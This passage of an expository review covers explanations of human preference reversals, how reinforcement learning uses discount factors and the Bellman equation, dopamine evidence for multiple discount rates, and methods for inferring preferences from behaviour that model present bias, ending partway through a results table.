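Suppose α is 3/7 in the running task, so that events one day away get a weight of 0.7 and events two days away get about 0.54. On day 0, the effort seems to cost 4.2 on average and the benefit seems worth 4.3, so a typical person narrowly plans to do the task. On day 1, they feel the full cost of 6 but see the benefit as only 5.6, so they skip it. Unlike the person who worries about disappearing rewards, they reverse their plan, because on day 1 the benefit is still a day away and they perceive it imprecisely. An observer who knew the true values could predict the reversal, but the person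 could not, so they have no reason to bind themselves. If someone convinced them on day 1 that the benefit was worth 8, they would do the task.

The model also predicts that people shrink their estimates towards what is typical, which need not be zero. If outings are usually worth 1, a dull one worth 0.5 should look better the further away it is. Ordinary discounting does not predict this, because postponing a pleasant event can never make it more attractive under a positive discount function that falls with delay.

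Gabaix and Laibson collect several findings that fit their account. Monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. People who had to wait an hour before dividing up work between dates chose more patiently. Teaching older workers about the benefits of delaying their Social Security claims cut early retirement by four percentage points a year later. Each result has other possible explanations. For example, an hour's wait might also let an impulse pass. But it is hard to see how a fixed discount function could explain the monkeys' much greater patience when foraging.

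People who pay to restrict themselves are harder for the model to explain. Gabaix and Laibson see the general lack of commitment products as evidence for the model, but they accept that present bias may exist alongside imperfect foresight.

### Difficult calculations

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether hyperbolic choices appear even when nobody has to wait. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and "atemporal mirrors", such as $50 reduced by 4 per cent 12 times. The mirrors paid out immediately and had a correct value, here $30.64.

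With the mirrors, people marked payments down too much after a few steps and too little after many, so their answers followed a hyperbola. The annual discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay, and by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps in the mirrors, or 86 per cent as much. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, which looks like present bias even though the mirrors involved no delay. Across individuals, answers to the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.34, which is high for a predictor of choices over time.

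Enke and colleagues also asked other participants how sure they were of their answers, and repeated some questions to check for consistency. In answers that showed no doubt or inconsistency, impatience fell with longer delays only 10 per cent as strongly as in the rest. The same person also looked more hyperbolic on questions they felt less sure about. The pattern became stronger when the researchers wrote dates or amounts of money as arithmetic problems and set a time limit.

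Most of the delayed payments were hypothetical, but a version with real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results for doubt and inconsistency. The mirror method is in dispute. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) re-analysed Oprea's earlier study, which used mirrors of risky choices. In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity*, they argued that its result came from the 75 per cent of participants who made mistakes on comprehension questions. Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result still holds on average among the other 25 per cent, though not at the median. Enke and colleagues' findings on doubt and on harder questions do not depend on mirrors, so this criticism of the risk study does not apply to them.

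### Reversals that remain

Difficulty explains the shape of the curve much better than it explains reversals. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, keeping the gap between them the same, people became more patient, and the implied annual discount rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised the rate by almost 4 points. The shift towards patience was no larger among people who doubted their answers or when the questions were harder. Enke and colleagues conclude that this smaller effect reflects something other than calculation errors.

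Work experiments provide stronger evidence because they return to the same people. The Berkeley students faced the same trade-offs when they planned their work for week 2 and when they later cut it, so a student who found the trade-offs confusing should have been confused both times. Confusion would make the answers noisier, but there is no obvious reason it would lower them on the day. The risk of not getting paid can't easily explain the cut either, since the completion payment did not depend on the schedule. Some students might have been busier than they expected, but ordinary surprises should also have left others with more free time. Surprises could explain an average cut only if students consistently overestimated their free time, which Gibson's results suggest is possible.

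People also don't endorse some of their own reversals. The Indian data-entry workers kept setting targets that could only cost them money, and some of the drinkers gave up money for an incentive to stay sober. Someone who expected to change their mind only for good reasons would have no reason to do either. Both behaviors are also harder to dismiss as mistakes than the gym members' one-off choices.

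Errors probably account for most of the hyperbolic shape in lists of choices about money, but present bias better explains why people repeatedly postpone unpleasant work and pay to stop themselves from postponing it. Risk could contribute to either pattern, but its share is harder to estimate because few experiments measure how much participants trust the promises made to them.

### Telling the explanations apart

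An observer can learn a lot by asking a person the same question before the day of the choice and again on the day, offering in advance to restrict the person's options, and then changing one feature of the choice.

| Explanation | Does the ranking reverse? | Does the person want to be bound? | What should change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Yes | Yes, if they foresee it | A deadline or penalty |
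| Unknown risk of loss | No | No | A credible guarantee |
| Uncertain date | Yes, if the reward doesn't come early | No | Announcing the exact date |
| Preference for certainty | Yes | Yes, if they foresee it | Making the immediate option uncertain too |
| Unclear foresight | Yes | No | A vivid, accurate description of the later outcome |
| Difficult calculations | Not systematically | No | Simpler wording or a worked total |

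No single kind of evidence is enough to tell these explanations apart. A naive present-biased person and someone who can't foresee the future clearly both reverse their preferences, and neither asks for a restriction on their later choices. However, they should respond differently to information. Someone who skips exercise because they can't picture its benefits should exercise more once they understand them, while a present-biased person may accept all the information and still stay at home. This test can fail if the information is unconvincing or if a vivid description adds an immediate pleasure of its own.

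Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji (2002) show in *Can We Really Observe Hyperbolic Discounting?* that when people face uncertainty, exponential discounting is compatible with behaviour that researchers had attributed to self-control problems. An experiment on preference reversals therefore has to control both the dates and what participants learn between the two choices.

### What a learner should do

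If a person discounts a reward because it may disappear, the risk belongs in the learner's model of the world, and the reward function should record the reward's full value. Suppose someone skips the running task because they think the benefit has a 70 per cent chance of arriving. On day 1 the task is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 to them, the same as to the present-biased person, but they would also have valued it at −0.4 on day 0 and would never have planned to do it. A learner that treated the 0.7 as impatience would wrongly predict that they would still refuse if the benefit were guaranteed.

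A preference learner should respect a sensible hedge unless the learner has better information about the risk than the person does. Holding the blackbird to its original plan just before day 10 would lower its expected value by about 9 units. A tool that locks people into their plans could similarly harm those who switch because a payment is late or an employer has proved unreliable.

When the person lacks information, the learner should supply it and let them choose again. If the problem is arithmetic, it can show the total cost of a loan or the final balance of a savings plan. Enke and colleagues argue that policy should try to reduce errors of this kind instead of treating them as preferences. People may welcome the help. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (2021) reports that people who were unsure of their choices were about twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more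 patient. Their willingness to follow advice doesn't prove that it is right, so the learner should check whether people stick with the new choice once they understand it.

These steps are less burdensome than a penalty or a lock and do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, so a learner has reason to try them first. If a person trusts the promise, understands the outcome and still abandons a plan they had asked for help in keeping, present bias is the most likely explanation. The learner then faces a real conflict between the person's earlier and later selves, which more information will not resolve.

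## Discounting in reinforcement learning compared with human discounting

A system that plans on someone's behalf needs a discount function of its own. In reinforcement learning, the standard choice is exponential, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that a programmer sets. The system tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₁ is the reward one step from now, r₂ the reward two steps from now, and so on. Economists use the same formula for a time-consistent person, but programmers usually choose γ for reasons that have little to do with anyone's patience.

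### What γ is for

If an agent runs indefinitely without discounting, a policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total, so the totals can't rank them. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The weights of the ordinary hyperbola fall too slowly to keep the total finite, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that weights of the form 1/(1 + kt)^a keep it finite when a is above 1 and rewards have an upper limit. Skalse and Abate keep the ordinary hyperbola and mostly assume that every episode ends.

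γ can also stand for a risk. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of shutting down at each step, 0.99^t is its chance of still being there to collect a reward t steps away. And in tasks such as navigation, discounting makes an agent prefer short routes, which save time and energy.

Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, although about 37 per cent of the total weight falls on rewards beyond it. A step may last a tenth of a second for a robot and a day for a calendar assistant, so the same γ can mean a horizon of ten seconds or of more than three months.

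A shorter horizon (a lower γ) often makes learning easier. If every step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted total is nearly ten times as large with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.9. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) show the benefit and the drawback of a short horizon in a simulated maze with small random rewards and two reliable large ones. At a fork far from a large reward, an agent with a low γ chose almost at random. At a fork next to a large reward, an agent with a high γ did worse because it also counted the random rewards further on. After limited experience, agents with a single γ made the best choice at most 83 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for agents that learned with two values of γ.

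Lowering γ can be good engineering when training is noisy, but the noise is a poor reason to think that the people the system serves care less about next year. γ is a setting that a programmer can change without learning anything new about those people, whereas an estimate of a person's discount function is a claim about that person and can be wrong.

### Where the Bellman equation fails

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long plan into single steps. If action a leads from state s to state s′, then

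V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)].

When the outcome is uncertain, V(s′) becomes an average over possible next states. The agent can store one value for each state and reuse it because γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … equals γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), where the sum in parentheses is the value the agent will assign to the same rewards tomorrow.

With a discount function D, today's agent values future rewards at D(1)r₁ + D(2)r₂ + …, while tomorrow's agent will value them at r₁ + D(1)r₂ + …. By Strotz's result, only exponential discounting makes one total a fixed multiple of the other for every set of rewards.

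The Bellman equation can give the wrong value even when nobody reverses a plan. In the running example, the task takes 6 units of effort on day 1 and brings a benefit of 8 on day 2. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 1. On day 1 the task is worth −6 + 0.8 × 8 = +0.4, so the person does it. On day 0 it is worth 0.8 × (8 − 6) = +1.6, but a Bellman calculation would multiply the day-1 value by 0.8 and get only 0.32. If signing up on day 0 took 1 unit of effort, an agent using 0.32 would refuse, although signing up is worth 1.6 − 1 = +0.6 by the person's own day-0 weights.

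Skalse and Abate avoid the error by labelling each value with the delay at which discounting starts. In this example, doing the task is worth 0.4 if day 1 counts as the present and 1.6 if it counts as one day away. An exponential discounter needs only one of these figures, since the other is always a fixed multiple of it.

### Weights attached to dates

The condition for time consistency that Lattimore and Hutter proved also covers weights that depend on the date itself. If d(k, t) is the weight that the agent on date k gives to a reward on date t, the condition is that for each k there is a number α_k such that

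d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

A designer can therefore build any time-consistent agent by choosing weights for the calendar dates and never revising them, except to multiply them all by the same number. For example, date t could have a weight of 1/t². On date 1, a reward the next day counts for a quarter as much as one today. On date 100, it counts for 98 per cent as much. The agent becomes far more patient about a one-day wait, but it never changes its ranking of plans for the remaining dates. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a time-consistent function whose effective horizon grows in this way. If a programmer restarted the count at every decision, so that each new day became date 1, the agent would be time-inconsistent.

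Lattimore and Hutter note that people may also become less short-sighted as they get older. This change makes someone inconsistent only if, at 20, they rank spending at 60 and spending at 61 differently from how they will at 60.

A form of the Bellman equation still works for fixed date weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) divides the weighted total of future rewards by the sum of the remaining weights. If w_t is the weight on date t and W_t is the sum of all weights from t onwards, today's value is

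V_t = (w_t · r_t + W_{t+1} · V_{t+1}) / W_t.

So the equation requires preferences at different dates to agree, and exponential weights are only one way to achieve that. The paper extends its learning results only to weights that fall faster than some exponential, which excludes 1/t².

Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from changing plans, measured by the first date's discount weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights from one date to the next. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is ignoring rewards beyond a very distant cut-off. But if the weights shift slightly at every step, the changes add up, and the loss can grow almost in proportion to the number of steps.

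### Building agents that do not discount exponentially

Programmers can make an artificial agent discount like a person, perhaps to simulate one, by combining several learners that each discount exponentially. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) modelled an agent as a collection of "micro-agents", each with its own γ, and found that the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically. Fedus et al. (2019) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning by solving the same problem for many values of γ and combining the results.

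When k = 1, the average of γ^t over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t). With a limited number of learners, accuracy depends on which values of γ they use. Averaging over ten learners with evenly spaced values (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) gives exactly the right weight for the next step, but a weight about 31 per cent too low at 30 steps. Accuracy at long delays requires more learners with γ close to 1.

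The combined values can also be misleading, because each learner's values may be computed as if that learner will control the later choices too. In the gym example, with its rewards of −1, −16 and 30, learners with γ above 8/15 value buying as if the agent will exercise, and the rest as if it will go home. Averaging over all of them gives buying a value of about 1.76, although the best available plan is worth only 1. At the gym, the average value of exercising is −1, so the agent goes home, behaving like a naive planner. Schultheis and colleagues criticize the 2019 method on different grounds, because its values and policy don't depend on elapsed time. It therefore can't represent someone who chooses differently in the same situation after some time has passed.

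Their own method works in continuous time and makes value depend on the state and the time since the start. They interpret the discount function as S(t), the chance that the task has not ended by time t. At time t, a reward due at a later time u gets the weight S(u)/S(t). They derive a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation, then train a neural network to satisfy it at randomly sampled states and times. They test the method on two simulated problems.

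With a hyperbolic S(t), the agent becomes more patient over time but keeps its plans, like the person who faced an unknown risk of losing a reward. If S(t) is 1/(1 + t), as in the gym example, exercise is worth −16 + 20 = +4 once the agent has arrived at the gym, so it exercises. The resolute planner also exercised, but this agent does so because the risk that the task will end has fallen.

Equilibrium methods produce sophisticated planners instead. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, they usually keep two values. The first, W(s), is the long-run value of what later selves will actually do from state s, discounted by δ alone. The second is the current self's value for an action, r + βδW(s′), and the current self chooses the action that maximises it. In the example with β = 0.8, W on day 1 is 8 − 6 = 2, which gives the correct day-0 value of 1.6. With β = 0.7, the day-1 self would skip the task,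 so W is 0 and signing up has no value.

Yan, Wang and Zhu (2024) use a continuous-time version in *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* to study when a firm pays dividends and raises capital. The "present" lasts for a random length of time, after which control passes to the next self. In the equilibrium they find, a present-biased management starts paying dividends at a lower level of cash reserves than an exponential discounter would, which reduces the firm's value. They solve the model with exact formulas, whereas a learning system would have to estimate W from experience while the policies of its later selves were still changing.

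An equilibrium may not give a single prediction either. The agent that looks only two steps ahead waits forever for a growing payout, but if it foresees its own behaviour, it can follow a policy of stopping at every odd-numbered step or one of stopping at every even-numbered step. It collects 1/2 under the first policy and 2/3 under the second, and no later self has a reason to deviate from either. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy always exists when distant rewards matter less and less, but they regard the lack of a unique one as another reason to build time-consistent agents.

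### Discount rates in dopamine neurons

Animal brains may also combine several discount rates. In temporal-difference learning, an agent updates its value estimates using a prediction error. This error is the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state, minus its estimate for the current state. The activity of many dopamine neurons resembles this error. If each neuron has its own γ, a cue for a distant reward should excite some neurons much more than others.

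Masset and colleagues trained mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after about 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds. They recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria. Exponential curves fitted individual neurons better than hyperbolic ones. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away would keep about 2 per cent of its immediate value at a discount factor one standard deviation below the mean, and about 38 per cent at one standard deviation above.

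Because the neurons differ, their combined response contains information about both the timing and the size of a reward. The researchers could estimate the delay from the neurons' responses to the odour, but not after they shuffled which response belonged to which neuron. A model with varied discount factors did better than one with a single factor at every delay except the shortest.

In another task, the mice moved along a virtual track at a fixed speed towards a reward. Of 90 neurons, 53 became more active as the mice neared the reward and 32 became less active. Differences in the neurons' discount factors could also explain this pattern. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task had a correlation of 0.45, so a neuron's discount factor seems to be partly a stable property of the cell.

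The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes a companion study, with Margarida Sousa as first author, that varied both the size and the delay of the reward and also found relatively patient and impatient neurons. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to delayed rewards but kept their relative roles. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals have different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, a region involved in learning and action.

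These findings make it plausible that an animal could discount hyperbolically by combining exponential signals, but they don't establish that it does. The mice in Masset and colleagues' two tasks never had to choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. The companion study linked the neural signals to how mice anticipated rewards, not to how they chose between them. To predict a choice, researchers would need to know how much each neuron influences it, and Masset and colleagues leave open how the brain recruits different neurons for different tasks. The delays also lasted only a few seconds, whereas people's plans to save or exercise cover months.

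Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, show that gradual forgetting of learned values can also explain part of the pattern: why dopamine activity rises towards a reward in some regions and not in others. This weakens the evidence from the virtual track more than the evidence from the odours. The adaptation in the companion study may matter most for a preference learner, because if discounting shifts with the usual timing of rewards, a rate estimated in one setting may not apply in another.

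### Whose discount function should an assistant use?

Suppose an assistant has correctly learned a person's rewards for a course of physiotherapy. The exercises take 2 units of effort a day for 30 days and then bring 1 unit of benefit a day for a year. The assistant has to recommend either starting the course or skipping it.

| | γ = 0.95 per day | γ = 0.99 per day |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 20 days | 100 days |
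| Discounted effort | −31.4 | −52.1 |
| Discounted benefit | 4.3 | 72.1 |
| Total | −27.1 | +20.0 |
| Recommendation | Don't start | Start |

The recommendation changes at a γ of about 0.987. Both values in the table are ordinary settings for a reinforcement learning system, and a programmer could easily choose between them based on training speed.

Now suppose the person has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1. On the first morning, the course is worth −2 + 0.7 × (365 − 58), or about +213, to them. They also consider it worth doing on every earlier day and every later day of the course. They may still put it off, because starting tomorrow moves 2 units of effort from today to a later day, when those units count for only 1.4. With γ = 0.95, the assistant would advise them to give up a course that they want to complete on every one of those days.

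Copying the person's discount function would avoid that mistake but reproduce their preference reversals. In the running task with β = 0.7, an assistant that replanned each day with the person's current weights would book the session on day 0 and cancel it on day 1. It could instead fix its weights on the day the person installs it. It would then be time-consistent, and from the day after installation it would rank plans exactly as the long-run self does. But it would give extra weight to whatever happened on installation day, so it would help someone who installed it on day 0 to do the task and someone who installed it on day 1 to skip it.

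Planning with δ alone avoids this dependence on the installation date and lets the assistant use the ordinary Bellman equation. These practical advantages don't settle whether the long-run self should prevail when the person's selves disagree.

The designer should define the discount function in days or years, so that changing the length of a step doesn't change the advice. The assistant's model of the world should include real risks, and the discount function shouldn't count them again. If the model already includes a clinic's 1 per cent chance of closing each day and the assistant also uses γ = 0.99 to represent that risk, its effective horizon falls from 100 days to about 50. If training requires a low γ, the designer can still compare the resulting plans using the intended discount function before the assistant recommends one. But the designer can't simply replace the discount function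 after learning the rewards. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of a non-exponential discounter may not determine the rewards well enough to identify the right policy under another function.

An assistant can check whether its advice changes across the plausible range of discount functions. The choice of function matters in practice only if the advice changes, and in that case the assistant can show the person the month of effort and the year of benefit and ask what they want to do. In the physiotherapy case, the person would agree to the course whenever the assistant asked. They would be indifferent between starting the next morning and starting a day later if asked the evening before, but would choose to wait the extra day if asked that morning.

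## Inferring preferences with a model of the bias

A learner's model of how people choose can include their tendency to abandon some of their plans. Evans and colleagues founded this approach in a 2016 paper. They model how someone with given preferences, beliefs and biases would behave, then look for the combinations that best explain what a person actually did.

### From preferences to behaviour and back

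In the model, the probability that a person chooses action a in situation s is proportional to e^(α·EU), where EU is the action's expected utility. Under this softmax rule, better actions are more likely but not certain. If α is 0 the person chooses at random, and if α is very large they almost always choose the best action. Expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

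Here U is the undiscounted utility, d is how far ahead the person is looking, and k sets how steeply they discount. The next situation is s′, and a′ is the action they expect to take there. When the person actually acts, d is 0.

Naive and sophisticated people differ only in the delay they use to predict a′. A naive person uses a delay of d + 1, as if their later self will weigh things the way they do now. A sophisticated person uses a delay of 0, because their later self will choose in its own present.

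In the gym example, suppose the rewards are −1, −16 and 30, k is 1 and α is 2. One step in advance, exercising is worth +2, so a naive person expects to exercise with a probability of 98 per cent. At the gym, exercising is worth −1 and the actual probability is 12 per cent, as a sophisticated person foresees. The naive person therefore buys the membership with a probability of 87 per cent, and the sophisticated person with a probability of 18 per cent.

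A learner can use these probabilities to infer a person's type from their behaviour. Suppose it observes someone buy a membership and then go home. A naive person would do this 77 per cent of the time and a sophisticated person 16 per cent of the time. If the learner initially assigned equal probability to the two types, it should now assign an 83 per cent probability to this person being naive.

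That calculation took the rewards as known. Evans and colleagues treat the utilities, the person's beliefs about the world, k, α and the person's type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated) as unknown. Writing θ for one combination of all five, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ).

The method starts with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each parameter, divides the ranges into a grid of values and calculates the probability of every combination. The result is a joint distribution, so it can show, for example, that a high utility for one restaurant is plausible only if the person also discounts steeply. Checking every combination is practical for a small map with a few restaurants, but not for a record of someone's daily life.

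### The walk past the donut shop

In their main example, a person walks through a neighbourhood to find lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop, and a longer route avoids it. Another branch of the donut shop is closer to the starting point. Each place has an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards.

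Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the café is worth 4 and then 12. With k = 1 and no cost of walking, the options look like this:

| | At the start | At the door of the donut shop on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Donut shop on the route (5 steps) | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Nearer donut shop (3 steps) | 0.9 | – |
| Café by the short route (7 steps) | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Café by the detour (9 steps) | 1.5 | – |

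A naive person sets off for the café by the short route but ends up eating a donut, while a sophisticated person knows this would happen and takes the detour.

Neither walk makes sense for someone who plans well and has no present bias. If they wanted a donut, they would go to the nearer shop, and if they wanted the café, they would take the short route all the way. A learner must therefore conclude that the person's choices are either very noisy or time-inconsistent.

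The walks also put limits on how much the person likes the café. With the other numbers fixed, a naive person takes the short route and gives in only if the café's delayed utility is between 3.6 and about 18.7. Below that range they would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it they would not give in. A sophisticated person takes the detour only if the café's delayed utility is between 5.5 and about 18.7. In both cases the café is worth more than the donut in total, even though the naive person ate the donut.

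False beliefs can explain the same walks. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the person may have gone that way because they wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. When Evans and colleagues allow for this, their model infers a high utility for noodles only if it also infers that the person strongly believed the shop was open.

They then gave the model three episodes in which the person went to the donut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. The model estimated a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café, and this rose when the researchers made very noisy behaviour less likely in the prior. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The result shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, so an assistant should not hide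 the donut shop on that basis.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions from the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw one of the two walks after two earlier episodes that suggested the walker preferred the café. They knew the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it, and lower ratings to explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

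In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the short route and 40 for the detour. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. Both rated false beliefs and ordinary tastes, such as preferring one donut shop to the other, above time inconsistency. The model did so because time inconsistency produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities, so a single odd walk is weak evidence of temptation.

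In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three episodes, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the experiment does not establish that most people would make the same inference.

These experiments test whether the model's inferences about a person's preferences match the ones people make. They can't show that the inferences are correct, because the walker was fictional and had no preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues list a better standard of evaluation as a priority for later work.

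### Two sets of rewards

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* models temptation as a conflict between two reward functions. A simulated dieter has an impulsive system, which values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, and a deliberate system, which values them at −1 and 1. Choosing the smoothie requires self-control, which carries a penalty of ψ times the reward the impulsive system loses. If the snack will be eaten immediately, the dieter chooses the smoothie when ψ is at most 2. The impulsive system discounts rewards by a factor of 0.6 per step and the deliberate one by 0.99, so for a snack one step away the limit rises to 3.3. With a ψ of 3, the dieter eats a donut today but orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

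The paper's data were dieters' routes from every starting square on a grid with both snacks. Standard IRL inferred that the dieters liked donuts, because those who started next to the donut ate it. It made this mistake even with plenty of data and the correct discount rates. A learner with the right two-system model correctly inferred that only the impulsive system liked donuts.

In some cases, the learner had the right general model but was wrong about whether a dieter's impulsive system foresees being overruled later. It still ranked the snacks correctly when it wrongly assumed foresight, but it inferred the wrong preferences when it wrongly assumed no foresight.

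*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) uses a different model of the impulsive system, in which each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its attractiveness. Attractiveness can include familiarity or salience, so an impulsive choice might not reflect even a short-term want.

### The smoker who wants to quit

A learner with the wrong model can fit behaviour very well. Suppose a cigarette brings 6 units of pleasure today and 8 units of harm tomorrow, and the smoker has a β of 0.7. Real harm takes years, but a one-day delay keeps the arithmetic simple. Like the earlier treat with the same values, the cigarette is worth +0.4 at the moment of choice. From the long-run standpoint it is worth −2, and the smoker wants to quit.

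Suppose a learner is given the size of the harm and assumes exponential discounting with a factor close to 1. To reproduce the smoker's behaviour, it has to estimate the pleasure at 8.4. This implies that each cigarette leaves the person 0.4 better off, and an assistant that relied on this estimate might offer to order more. If the learner were instead given the pleasure and estimated the discount factor, it would arrive at 0.7 a day. This would imply that the smoker gives only 8 per cent weight to anything a week away, and the assistant might stop suggesting plans that the smoker would welcome.

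The learner with the inflated pleasure predicts the same amount of smoking as the correct model, even with softmax noise, because both put the value of smoking now at +0.4. Both also predict that the smoker will pay at most 0.4 units for the cigarette if the price is due immediately. Testing the learner's predictions on another year of such data would therefore not reveal the error.

The two models make different predictions about choices made in advance. If asked tonight whether to smoke tomorrow, the smoker would say no, while the learner predicts yes. But if such questions are a small part of the data, the learner can treat the answers as noise and still predict well overall. Offering a cure may not expose the error either, because a naive smoker who expects to quit tomorrow has no reason to accept it.

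Long-term goals cause a similar problem. Someone who does 30 days of unpleasant physiotherapy for a later benefit behaves, on each of those days, like someone who enjoys the exercises. A learner that inferred that the person enjoys them could predict their behaviour correctly for a month, but would wrongly predict that they would turn down a quicker treatment if one became available.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning that still rely on exponential discounting. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Ignoring present bias probably does little harm there, since a route's benefits and drawbacks all arrive within a short time, but it matters more when inferring preferences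 about smoking, saving and study.

### When a known bias helps

A bias that the learner understands can make behaviour more informative. The running task costs 6 units of effort today. Suppose the learner wants to know whether a person values the result at 8 or at 20. Someone without present bias does the task in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which value is correct. Someone with a β of 0.7 does it only if the benefit is above about 8.6, so their choice reveals the value. If the possible values are 4 and 8 instead, the unbiased person's choice is more informative, because they do the task only for the 8, while the biased person refuses in both cases.

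Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same effect in simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021). They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time to represent different biases, including short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. In small random environments, a learner that knew the bias could infer preferences better from biased behavior than from perfectly rational behavior. This held at some strength for every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

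They also simulated a driver with one of four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four produced much the same merge into traffic, and the learner gained almost no information. When the driver planned three steps ahead, some reward functions led to a merge and others to reckless overtaking. The learner then gained about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

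The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never consider a large one further away. If the learner assumes they considered both, it infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

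An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. Learners that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than those that assumed noisy rationality. So did learners that modeled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon, and vice versa. These results came from simulations, in which the researchers chose the bias and knew the true rewards.

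*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the predicted choice probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. This case is contrived because the person must deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the average KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities.

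Roughly, the condition means that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward grows, it can't become more likely again as the reward grows further. Some sophisticated planners violate it. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a person is willing to start a project for a reward of 9, refuses at 10 and is willing again at 11. The guarantee therefore may not cover the people for whom a learner most needs a model of present bias.

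Hong and colleagues also give a limit on the gap for people who discount too steeply, but it can be very loose. If the learner assumes a γ of 0.99 and the person's is 0.9, the limit is 180 times the number of actions times the largest possible reward. Their experiments were more encouraging. In data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, the inferred reward improved steadily as the model came closer to the players' real behaviour. However, the players' main error was misjudging gravity, so this is not direct evidence about present bias.

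### Learning the bias from data

Choosing a bias in advance is risky because different biases can produce similar behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

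They instead train a neural network to plan as the person does. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs the probability of each action. Once the network imitates the person well, the learner keeps it fixed and adjusts the rewards on a new map until the output matches what the person did there.

A learner can't infer both a person's rewards and their way of planning from behaviour alone, since some way of planning will fit the behaviour to any rewards. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the learner knows the rewards in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first train a neural network model of the person's planning on simulated optimal planners, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

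The methods were tested on 12 kinds of simulated planner in small grid worlds. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards.

| Learner | Naive | Naive, noisy | Sophisticated | Sophisticated, noisy | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 86.4% | 52.8% | 87.5% | 51.5% | 67.0% |
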